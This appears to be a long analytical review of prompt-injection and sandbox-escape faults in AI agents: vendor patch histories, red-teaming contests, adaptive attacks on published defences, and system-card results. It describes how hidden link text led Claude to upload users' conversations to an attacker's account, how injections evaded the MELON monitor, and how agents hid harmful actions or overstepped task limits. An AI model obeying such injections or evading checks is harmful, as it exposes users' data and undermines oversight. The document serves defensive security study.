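With the fix, Gemini CLI now requires someone to mark a folder as trusted and enforces the command list in every mode. Google warned that some existing workflows would stop loading their settings and that others might fail silently. Such disruption may be one reason vendors prefer small patches, which protect against one reported attack without breaking customers' software.

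OpenAI's workflow for spotting duplicate issues seemed carefully designed. A first agent, which was supposed to have no tools, read and classified an issue submitted by a stranger. A conventional program checked the classification, and then a second agent with a GitHub token acted on the result.

Both agents worked in the same folder, and every Codex run loads a standing instruction file from it. An attacker could make the first agent write that file. The agent's classification was acceptable, so the check passed, and the second agent began work with the attacker's text as its instructions. OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the project, made the sandbox read-only and added the instruction file to the list of protected files.

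### Whether the faults sit at handoffs

Meged argues that the underlying weakness in all three products was the handoff between parts of the harness. One part labels something safe, and another part with more power relies on that label without checking whether it still applies. He told Help Net Security that harnesses should check again when they use the result.

The second round at Anthropic illustrates this. A command that reads a file may be harmless if only the agent sees the contents, and so may a feature that publishes tool results if none of them is secret. A developer responsible for only one of them could test it thoroughly and never see a leak. The same is true of OpenAI's classifier and the program that checked it.

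However, careful testing of a single component might have caught some of the faults. Gemini CLI's command list let unpermitted commands through, which a tester could have found by permitting one command and trying another. The command checks at Anthropic and in IBM's first product also let through something they were meant to stop.

If a handoff is defined too loosely, the claim can't be wrong, since every attack on an agent passes through several components. A stricter version would count only cases in which every component does what its developers intended and the whole product still fails. OpenAI's shared folder and the Hugging Face download counts meet that standard, but Google's ignored command list doesn't. Handoffs are therefore an important source of faults that vendors miss, but Meged's cases don't show that they are the main one, especially since he was looking for them.

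A handoff can also fail because content changes between the permission check and the agent's use of it. The Next Web describes an attack in which someone edits a trusted user's issue after the workflow has started but before Claude reads it. The permission check has already passed, so the agent receives text that was not there when the check ran. Claude Code Action excludes comments written or edited after the trigger to prevent this. But *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, from CodeAnt AI, a company that sells code-review tools, reports a way for a user with limited rights to get later text into a run that could change code. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) points out that researchers have studied such races between check and use separately from attacks on agents' tools, although the two are often the same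 problem.

### A second series of patches

Anthropic went through a similar sequence with Claude Code on developers' own computers. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three reports from Check Point Research about a settings file stored with each project. The file lets a team share its settings, but anyone who can change the project can also change the file.

| Reported | Fault | Repair |
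|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2025 | The file could make commands run as soon as the user accepted a general warning about the project | 26 August: a clearer warning |
| 3 September 2025 | The file could approve outside tools in advance, so that a command ran before the user had read the warning | 22 September: outside tools wait for the user's approval |
| 28 October 2025 | The file could change the address to which Claude Code sends its requests, and the user's access key went there before the user answered | 28 December: no requests until the user agrees |

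The researchers found the second fault while testing the new warning Anthropic wrote in response to the first. They found the third by continuing through the list of settings the file could control. Anthropic could have gone through the same list in July and asked what would happen if a stranger had written each setting. Perhaps it did and missed something, but the order of the repairs suggests it was more likely responding to one report at a time.

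The last repair is the broadest because it stops all network requests before consent, including any that depend on settings nobody has examined yet. The first gave users more information about a danger. The last repair also took the longest, at 61 days, compared with 36 and 19 for the others.

A product that skilled people constantly attack will have more published faults than one nobody examines, so repeated bypasses don't prove that a vendor is careless. It also isn't obvious that Anthropic should have redesigned the whole permission system after the first report, since a narrow patch could protect users sooner. But after the second report, it had good reason to examine everything else the same file or list allowed.

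### The permitted destination as the way out

The sandbox where Claude runs code for Claude.ai users is supposed to block all but a few outside connections. One permitted connection is to Anthropic's own application programming interface (API), the service through which programs use Claude. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* (2026) describes stealing data through this connection. Oasis sells products that control what agents can access.

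The attack begins with a pre-filled link of the kind companies have used to plant recommendations. Oasis found that such a link could include text that Claude would read but the user would not see in the message box. According to TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai*, the hidden text includes an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. It tells Claude to search the user's earlier conversations for sensitive material, put it in a file and upload the file using that key. The sandbox allows the upload because the destination is Anthropic, and the file arrives in the attacker's account.

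The third flaw helped the attacker find victims. Addresses on claude.com could redirect visitors to any other site without checking it, and Google's advertising system checked only the name of the site in an advert's link. An attacker could therefore buy an advert that appeared to lead to Claude but sent visitors to another site. Users were at risk even without connected apps or special settings.

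Anthropic's API serves millions of accounts and Hugging Face lets anyone publish, but people who write rules permitting a destination normally assume that everything there belongs to someone trustworthy. The storage service that AWS left reachable from AgentCore's sandbox has the same problem. A better rule would also check whose account receives the data. For example, the gateway could reject any access key that isn't the current user's.

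When Oasis published its findings on 18 March 2026, Anthropic had fixed the hidden-text flaw and was working on the other two. Oasis Security later reported an attack on Claude's desktop app that started with a different kind of link, and said Claude could still upload files to an attacker's account through the API. The first fix was again to the injection's entry point, which left the upload route open to the next injection.

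### Old faults in a new setting

Eykholt and colleagues say that many vulnerabilities in agents are not really new. There is a lot of truth in this, since security engineers have known for decades about weak isolation, excessive permissions, and programs that a stranger can trick into misusing their legitimate access. One way to test the claim is to ask whether an attack would still work if an ordinary program did the language model's job in a fixed way.

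| Case | Familiar weakness | What the attack needed from the model |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's tests, bug-fixing assistant | Incomplete command list, weak isolation | To run commands suggested by an issue |
| IBM's tests, agent platform | Weak isolation, leftover files | Nothing, if the attacker used the debugging page |
| ChatGPT Agent | Two conventional software flaws | To follow hijacking instructions that made the flaws exploitable |
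| Claude Code's settings file | Settings that act before the user consents | Nothing |
| Claude Code Action, third round | Too broad a list of approved websites | To fetch pages in an order that spelled out a secret |
| Gemini CLI, command list | A restriction that the software ignored | To run a command suggested by an issue |
| Claudy Day | Unchecked redirects, shared destination | To search conversations and upload the results |

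Two of the seven attacks would work without a model, so a conventional penetration tester could find them without knowing anything about language models. The other five also rely on old weaknesses, but a fixed program would never have triggered them. An ordinary script for diagnosing bugs might for years call the same utilities as IBM's first product, and their hidden features would do no harm because the script would never use them.

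The claim is right about the weaknesses but can mislead about their severity. When an attacker can influence what the agent does next, a flaw that used to be unreachable may become easy to reach. CAISI's team nearly discarded two such flaws. Anthropic likewise set aside a flaw that allowed arbitrary files to be read, and Meged used it in his next two attacks.

Other evidence suggests that command lists are a poor defence. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a tool in which a language model proposes ways around a list of forbidden commands and then tries them in a sandbox. Its developers ran it on 1,709 lists collected from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. The lists of permitted commands in IBM's first product and at Anthropic also failed, although such lists should do better because they block whatever the developer hasn't thought of.

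The 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin added a category for coding agents and excluded attacks that only changed what a model wrote. To win in this category, a contestant had to cross a security boundary through ordinary use of the product. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Rashidi reports that several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used faults that someone had already disclosed to the vendor. In those cases, the vendor still needed to repair the fault before someone else found it.

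## Experiments: fixed test sets against attackers who adapt

A penetration test shows how one product failed against one team, but not how much the result depended on that team or the time it had. To measure this, researchers have to keep the agent the same and change the attacker.

CAISI compared existing attacks with ones written for a specific model in an experiment it published in January 2025. The agent it tested ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at resisting the attacks that come with AgentDojo. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI wrote new attacks for this model using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then tried them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack hijacked the agent 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks.

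The team held tasks back for scoring, so it can't have reached 81% just by fitting its attacks to those tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the victim's set-up. The experiment shows that much better attacks existed, but CAISI doesn't say how much work they took, so it's unclear how hard it would be for an outsider to find one.

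CAISI also repeated its attacks 25 times for each of five malicious tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded at all five tasks, so repetition must have helped much more with some tasks than with others. The average also doesn't reflect how harmful each task was, since one was to send a harmless email and another was to run a malicious program.

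### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied the same idea to 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose whichever attack seemed most likely to beat each defence, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

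The main attack on agents was an automated search. A language model wrote an injection, the search tried it on the defended agent, and another model scored how close it came to working on a scale from 1 to 10. The first model then used a selection of earlier attempts and their scores to write a new injection. The search made up to 800 attempts in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

The table compares this search with AgentDojo's standard attack for three of the defences. Spotlighting uses special markers to show the model which text to trust. PIGuard is a separate model that scans incoming text for injections. MELON runs the agent a second time with a request for a summary in place of the user's request. It raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls, since the user's request can't have caused them.

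| Defence | Model | Scenarios where the standard attack worked | Scenarios where the search succeeded | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 82 |
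| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a vendor using it could not have told whether any defence helped. Against the search, Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, which suggests that it did help, though results vary a lot between runs of the search and the true difference could be smaller. PIGuard also helped, but it reduced the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

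The search also succeeded more often when it had details of the defence. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3, it succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about how MELON works. With full details, it soon found that an injection could tell the agent to behave normally whenever the agent's task was to summarise, and the success rate rose to 95%. For defences that scan text, the search also received the scanner's confidence score, which a real outsider would seldom see.

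Nasr and colleagues left out an important group of defences, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted content, so an injection could not have changed what it did in most of the test scenarios. The researchers note that such defences suit only a limited range of tasks. Their results apply to defences that let the model read untrusted content while it is still deciding what to do, and don't show that every defence fails against a persistent attacker.

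#### People against the search

The researchers also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents in AgentDojo and together beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both the people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. But the best individual succeeded on only 75%, and the other two people who tried all 29 did worse than the search.

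People therefore did better than the search mainly because there were many of them, each with different ideas, and only one run of the search. This fits the argument from bug bounties that a vendor gains more from adding new testers than from giving the same testers more time.

In the same contest, fewer than 1% of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting succeeded. A vendor could truthfully report either that participants beat this defence or that it stopped more than 99% of their attacks.

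### How 100% and 3% can describe the same contest

Suppose a contest sets ten goals and attackers make 100 attempts at each. If 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the success rate per attempt is 3%. The attackers reached 100% of the goals if there were three successes for each, but only 10% if all 30 were for the same goal.

The rate per attempt and the rate per goal can't be calculated from each other. A vendor can use the rate per attempt to estimate roughly how many tries an attacker needs, and the rate per goal to see how many kinds of harm an attacker who keeps trying can cause.

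Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, ran a much larger contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. The contest used 44 simulated scenarios, such as a medical clerk with access to patients' records. An attempt succeeded if the agent broke one of its rules in the way the scenario specified.

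About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded. Yet every model failed repeatedly on every behaviour the contest tested, so the rate per behaviour was 100%. The paper also gives an overall rate of 12.7%, apparently because it divides the successes by user sessions instead of attempts. On that measure, attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk by one of the people who ran the contest, reported both a 100% success rate and one violation in every 25 chats.

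#### The injection contest

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest limited to indirect prompt injection. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models. An attack had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

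The strongest and weakest models differed on both measures:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Behaviours with at least one success, out of 37 | 13 | 37 |

Opus 4.5 faced an average of about 324 attempts per behaviour. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread them evenly, attackers should have succeeded at least once on about 30 of the 37 behaviours, but they succeeded on only 13. Uneven effort may explain some of the gap, but the model probably resisted some attacks almost completely and was fairly weak against others. A vendor would want to know which attacks fall into each group, and the average success rate doesn't show that.

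The scoring rules also made a large difference. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts. The success rate among submissions was 12.8%, four times the published figure.

The requirement to hide the attack lowered the rates further. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. Opus 4.5 both carried out the action and hid it in 0.5% of attempts. It hid only about 24% of the actions it carried out, which implies that it carried out the action in about 2% of attempts. For a vendor worried about payments or deleted files, the higher figures are more relevant, since the damage is done even if the user notices afterwards.

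Anthropic proposed this contest, and its models performed best. But participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and most models had a similar number of attackers.

Comparing two rates per goal is fair only if both attackers had the same number of tries. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark with 90 test cases, gives different types of attack the same number of attempts and then compares how many cases each one broke.

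Cost is another possible measure. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a whole subject area. The estimate for Grok 4.5 is about $58. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a search costing about $14,200 found no such jailbreak. This measure is easy to understand and accounts for failed attempts, but these figures cover only combinations of publicly known techniques, so a more inventive attacker might pay less.

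### Attacks that carry over between models

After the injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

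The same pattern appeared in Gray Swan's earlier contest, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also stresses it. CAISI helped analyse the injection contest, so its article is not an independent check. A test set made up of attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look more secure than it is. An attacker who doesn't know which model a product uses would do best to practise on the most resistant model available.

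Some attacks also worked across tasks. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Of the five such families of attack, four each came entirely from one participant. Contest results may therefore depend heavily on whether a few particular people take part. The same must be true of a vendor's red team, which is usually much smaller.

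A successful attack did not always work again on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, repeat attempts succeeded at least half the time. A regression test that replays an old attack only once can therefore miss the fault. If the attack works half the time on the unprotected product, the chance of missing the fault is 50% with one replay and about 3% with five independent replays.

### Models released in 2026

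The best new models seem to resist known attacks better. In Gray Swan's tests of early 2025, a set of proven attacks produced violations of nearly all behaviours on most models within ten attempts. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes an injection test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the rate at which models failed within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

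The two tests used different scenarios and attacks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the gap for the best models is too large to dismiss. The Nvidia figure shows that a recently released model is not necessarily resistant to attacks. Capability is also a poor guide to resistance. In the injection contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

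Gray Swan says it pays for the tracker's tests itself and controls what it publishes. It also does private evaluations for AI companies, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model came last on injection, so the partnership doesn't appear to have helped the model there.

Fifteen attempts is few compared with the injection contest, where people made more than 300 per behaviour on Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent, 300 of them would raise the attack success rate against Gemini 4 Argon from 2.3% at 15 attempts to about 37%. The real figure is probably lower because attempts aren't fully independent.

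Training may also have made the new results look better. After the injection contest, Gray Swan gave participating AI companies the successful attacks on their own models so that the companies could improve those models. A model trained on those attacks would probably do well on similar ones but might do less well against someone who invents a new approach, which is how several of the twelve defences failed.

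Two published results for GPT-5.6 Sol differ widely. *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (The Space Lab, 2026) describes a comparison Anthropic published, in which Gray Swan's benchmark attacks succeeded against the model 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. OpenAI reports that the model failed against 0.05% of direct injection attempts by GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. Both figures may be correct, since they use different attacks and units, and OpenAI had trained the model to resist GPT-Red.

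Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran GPT-Red on a copy of the injection contest with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with a small share for the human participants. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's result by running GPT-Red themselves, because the company keeps it internal. If the result holds up, a vendor with enough computing power can now test more thoroughly than a crowd could in 2025, at least for injections.

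#### Whether the ranking survives

In the experiment by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks hardly changed the ranking of the undefended models but narrowed the gaps between them. Under the standard attack, one model trained to resist injections had an attack success rate of 5%, compared with 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the adaptive search, the rates were 96% and 100%.

The models' ranking in the injection contest was also fairly stable, both during the contest and when the researchers reran the attacks. But it did not hold across model generations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the contest, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first in the 2026 tracker.

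Cisco, which sells security products, found larger changes when it tested 15 models with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker adapted to each reply. The attacks tried to get harmful content from chat models, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were the most resistant to single prompts, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was the most resistant in conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* adds that the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.1% with single prompts to 73.3% in conversations, while the rate against another Amazon model, Nova Micro, fell from 64.9% to 30.9%.

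A fixed test can probably distinguish a very weak model from a very strong one, but it is a poor basis for choosing between models with similar scores, especially if the product will face attackers who adapt to the model's responses.

### From contest agents to products

The contest agents were easier to attack than most products. In the injection contest, attackers could read the whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off any filters that normally protect their models, and most models ran without their reasoning mode. In Cisco's conversations, turning reasoning on cut the attack success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%.

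In other ways, the contest was harder for attackers than real attacks are. Each injection had one chance to work, with no follow-up message, and the attacker controlled only one piece of content. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

More realistic scenarios may also produce lower success rates. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time in the coding scenarios, which the organisers based on real coding sessions, and 4.8% of the time in scenarios with other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models may have seen similar coding sessions in their safety training.

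Prizes influenced what people tried. The 2025 agent contest rewarded the number of successes and the speed of finding them, which favours a template that works in many places over a difficult attack that works in one. Nasr and colleagues gave extra money for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. This may explain why attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash in their contest succeeded 23.8% of the time with a filter called PromptGuard and only 9.3% without it. People who had already beaten the filter probably kept submitting shorter versions of the same attack, so the higher rate is unlikely to mean that the filter helped attackers.

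Counting every success also makes a contest look different from a bug bounty. Successes in the injection contest accumulated at a roughly constant rate, whereas discoveries in the HackerOne programmes slowed soon after launch. A bounty programme normally pays once for each fault, but the contest organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an old attack with one word changed could count as a new success. The 8,648 successes probably represent far fewer distinct weaknesses.

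There is some direct evidence that practice on simulated agents carries over to real ones. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then had it attack the live agent. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. Zou also says that attacks from the 2025 contest work on production systems, but gives no figures.

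*GreyZone* (2026) is a benchmark for comparing automated red-teaming services, using 46 attack scenarios on ten real agent applications that other developers built. Its first two case studies show that attacks can develop over several interactions with an application, and that testers have to check more than the agent's replies to know whether an attack worked. It does not yet compare the services broadly.

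Network and storage faults are mostly missing from all these contests. In the injection contest's tool scenarios, the tools' answers came from another language model or from text written in advance, so no data could leave over a real network. The scoring program checked only for the specified harmful action. Each scenario started with a prepared conversation and ended after the agent's next turn, so a false memory that took effect two weeks later could not have counted as a successful attack.

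Contests of this kind could have revealed only part of the DNS leak in Claude Code. They could have measured how often the model followed instructions hidden in a source file, but would not have tested the list that let Claude Code's network tools run without approval. In AgentCore, DNS lookups could leave the sandbox whichever model a customer used, so injections against a model with simulated tools would not have revealed the flaw, however many were tried.

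## Vendor test reports, product surveys and incidents

A vendor can test what the contests left out, because it has the real harness, network and memory store. Outsiders learn about this testing mainly from system cards, the reports that vendors publish with new models. Recent cards include detailed figures on prompt injection but much less information about networks and memory.

### What the newest cards cover

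OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on 3 September 2026. On 29 September, it added an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about dots, which are agents that run on Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, works continuously, and follows up with people through ChatGPT, text messages, email and Slack. Because a dot keeps reading new mail, an attacker has many chances to reach it.

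Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every reported injection test, though in at least some conditions it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. The July results for Opus 5 are therefore a fair guide to Opus 5.5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives two of those results, which the table shows alongside OpenAI's.

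| Test | Tester | Amount of testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, instructions hidden in content | OpenAI, using its automated attacker GPT-Red | Not given | 0.21% of attempts succeeded |
| Astra, Gray Swan's benchmark | Gray Swan, with OpenAI | 1,810 prepared attacks | 8.5% chance of a success within 15 attempts |
| Dots, hostile emails in bulk | OpenAI, using GPT-Red | 16,600 emails in 100 runs | No successes |
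| Dots, one email revised after each failure | OpenAI, using GPT-Red | 2,638 attempts in 100 series | No successes |
| Dots, attacks by people | OpenAI's staff and outside testers | Not given | Some successes, number not given |
| Claude Opus 5 in a browser | Anthropic | 129 scenarios | No successes |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's benchmark | Gray Swan | Up to 15 attempts per scenario | 2.0% chance of a success within 15 attempts |

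The email tests of dots come closest to testing a whole product. In the bulk test, each run delivered 334 harmless emails and 166 hostile ones written to make the dot disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. OpenAI also separately tested Auto-review, a second model in the harness that can block risky commands. OpenAI took records of its employees' dots, had Astra edit them so that the agent did something the user had not authorised, and checked whether Auto-review refused the action. OpenAI made 30 of these edited records in each of six categories.

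The appendix gives memory much less attention. It describes no test of whether an email can plant a false fact that takes effect later, as the MemGhost emails did. In the test with a revised email, every attempt started with a fresh context, so nothing one email left behind could help the next. The closest test had no attacker. OpenAI gave a dot a first task, then several related ones, then a final task, all in the same persistent environment, and checked whether it kept to the limits of each. The dot went moderately beyond its authority in 8.6% of cases with five tasks in between and in 19.7% with ten, for example by carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. An agent that has trouble keeping its own tasks apart may also have trouble keeping a stranger's text out of later work, but OpenAI did not test that.

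Network limits appear in the card among the tests of how dangerous Astra could be as a hacker. OpenAI built 22 challenges from software resembling parts of its internal systems, including three egress proxies, the gateways that control outbound traffic. Astra broke through one of the three proxies and 10 of the 22 targets overall. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke through one target and no proxies. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these parts alone, because containers and virtual machines surround them. The result is still a reason not to rely on a single gateway. The tests don't show whether data can leave a dot's own computer through DNS or any other route.

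Anthropic's tests have a similar emphasis. For Opus 5, it lists malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, automated influence operations, and resistance to prompt injection, but not sandbox networking or memory. Anthropic ran its agent tests for Opus 5.5 without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the results describe the model better than the product.

A vendor may have run a test that its card doesn't mention. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards and omits anything that might help attackers from the public version. It may have checked the dots' computers for DNS leaks without saying so. A customer can't tell whether a vendor left out such a test or never thought of DNS.

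Google published model and safety cards for Gemini 4 Argon, but announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, two weeks later. In the AI newsletter *AI #192*, thezvi writes that this largely invalidated his review of the Argon cards. Outside figures on resistance to injection are available for both models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in Gray Swan's public tracker, attackers had a 2.5% chance of success against Carbon within 15 attacks, close to Argon's 2.3%. The same tracker already lists GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI's September card also describes a model that has since changed.

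### How much a result of zero proves

If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For the 2,638 attempts with a revised email, that upper limit is 0.11%. But each attempt in a series builds on the one before, so the attempts aren't independent, and it is safer to count the 100 series. Up to 3% of such series might succeed. The limit is also 3% for the 100 runs of the bulk test, and it is 2.3% for the 129 browser scenarios.

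The series were also short, averaging about 26 attempts. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search took a median of 58 attempts to first succeed against GPT-5 Mini with no defence. If the search had stopped at 26, it would have missed more than half of the scenarios it eventually broke. GPT-Red may well be a faster attacker, and OpenAI gave it the dot's tool descriptions and rules on when to ask the user. An outsider would have to guess these, but can send more than 26 emails.

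A result of zero successful attacks also applies only to the kind of agent tested. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an unusually detailed breakdown of results by type of agent, number of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat reports that in a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

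Anthropic argued in a 13 November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real use, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

### Testing against a familiar attacker

OpenAI trains its models to resist GPT-Red, so its own results may not hold against other attackers. Its results for the three versions of GPT-5.6 can be compared with an outside benchmark. The first column of figures comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the second from Anthropic's card for Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

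| Model | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, success per attempt | Gray Swan's benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The two tests rank the models in opposite orders. A customer who relied on OpenAI's figures would choose Luna, but attackers using Gray Swan's methods would be more than twice as likely to succeed against Luna as against Sol. The differences in OpenAI's test are small and may be partly due to chance. OpenAI also updated its figures on 3 August, after Anthropic's card came out, so the versions tested may not be identical. Neither chance nor a change of version explains the large differences in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI's test probably measured mostly resistance to an attacker that all three models had already learned to resist.

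Astra's results have a similar gap. If attackers succeed 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, they must succeed in at least 0.57% of single attempts on average (8.5% divided by 15). That minimum is nearly three times GPT-Red's 0.21%.

Internal attackers can still be useful. On Gray Swan's attacks, which OpenAI did not write, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. (Anthropic's card gives 20.0% for Sol, probably because Anthropic used a different selection of attacks, so figures from different cards are only roughly comparable.) Training against GPT-Red is the most obvious reason for the improvement, although other changes between the models may have contributed. Schneier thinks it is impossible to prevent prompt injection in general but says developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted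 in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

### Faults that OpenAI found first

The Astra card gives some evidence that a vendor can find faults before outsiders do. All but one of the flaws in the set of 22 challenges were zero-days, meaning no fix existed yet. OpenAI is reporting them to the software's maintainers and withholding the names until that process is complete.

The search for jailbreaks allows a more direct comparison between insiders and outsiders. OpenAI used automated attackers that could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safety policies. One measured part of this work took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. It found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI then added protections. Four outside companies with less access found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

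This is a useful counterexample to the idea that outsiders always find more, but it is weaker than it looks because OpenAI doesn't say whether its own findings met the same criteria, or whether the outside companies tested before or after OpenAI had fixed them. Jailbreaks also suit automated search, since the attacker can try a prompt and read the answer.

#### Known faults at launch

Human testers attacked dots by impersonating coworkers, shopping sites and other agents. Dots resisted hostile attachments and hidden instructions, and attempts to send data from a company account to a private address failed. But the testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and in when dots asked the user for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, retested some of the scenarios and found that the change worked in those.

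OpenAI wrote that it was still addressing known vulnerabilities, but that releasing dots was appropriate "given the conditions required to exploit them". The attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several parts of the product. Many were hard to reproduce.

Vendors seldom publicly disclose this third history, in which they know of a fault and ship anyway. OpenAI deserves some credit for doing so, and the reasons it gives are sensible, but the earlier case reports make them less reassuring. ZombieAgent combined email, shared files and memory, and Elad Meged spent about three months working through one product's patches, so skilled researchers evidently do prepare such attacks. Permissive instructions may not be rare either, since people will want an always-on agent so that it can work without asking them.

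The repair was also a change to a policy the model reads, which guides the model but doesn't force it to comply. In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra did ordinary office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions but no hidden attack. It disclosed data improperly in 4.3% of cases without a confirmation policy and 4.5% with one. The policy helped the older Sol, whose rate fell from 14.1% to 8.8%. Dots may do better because their policy is newer and has higher priority, but Astra's result is a reason not to rely on confirmation alone to stop leaks.

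### A survey of 100 agents

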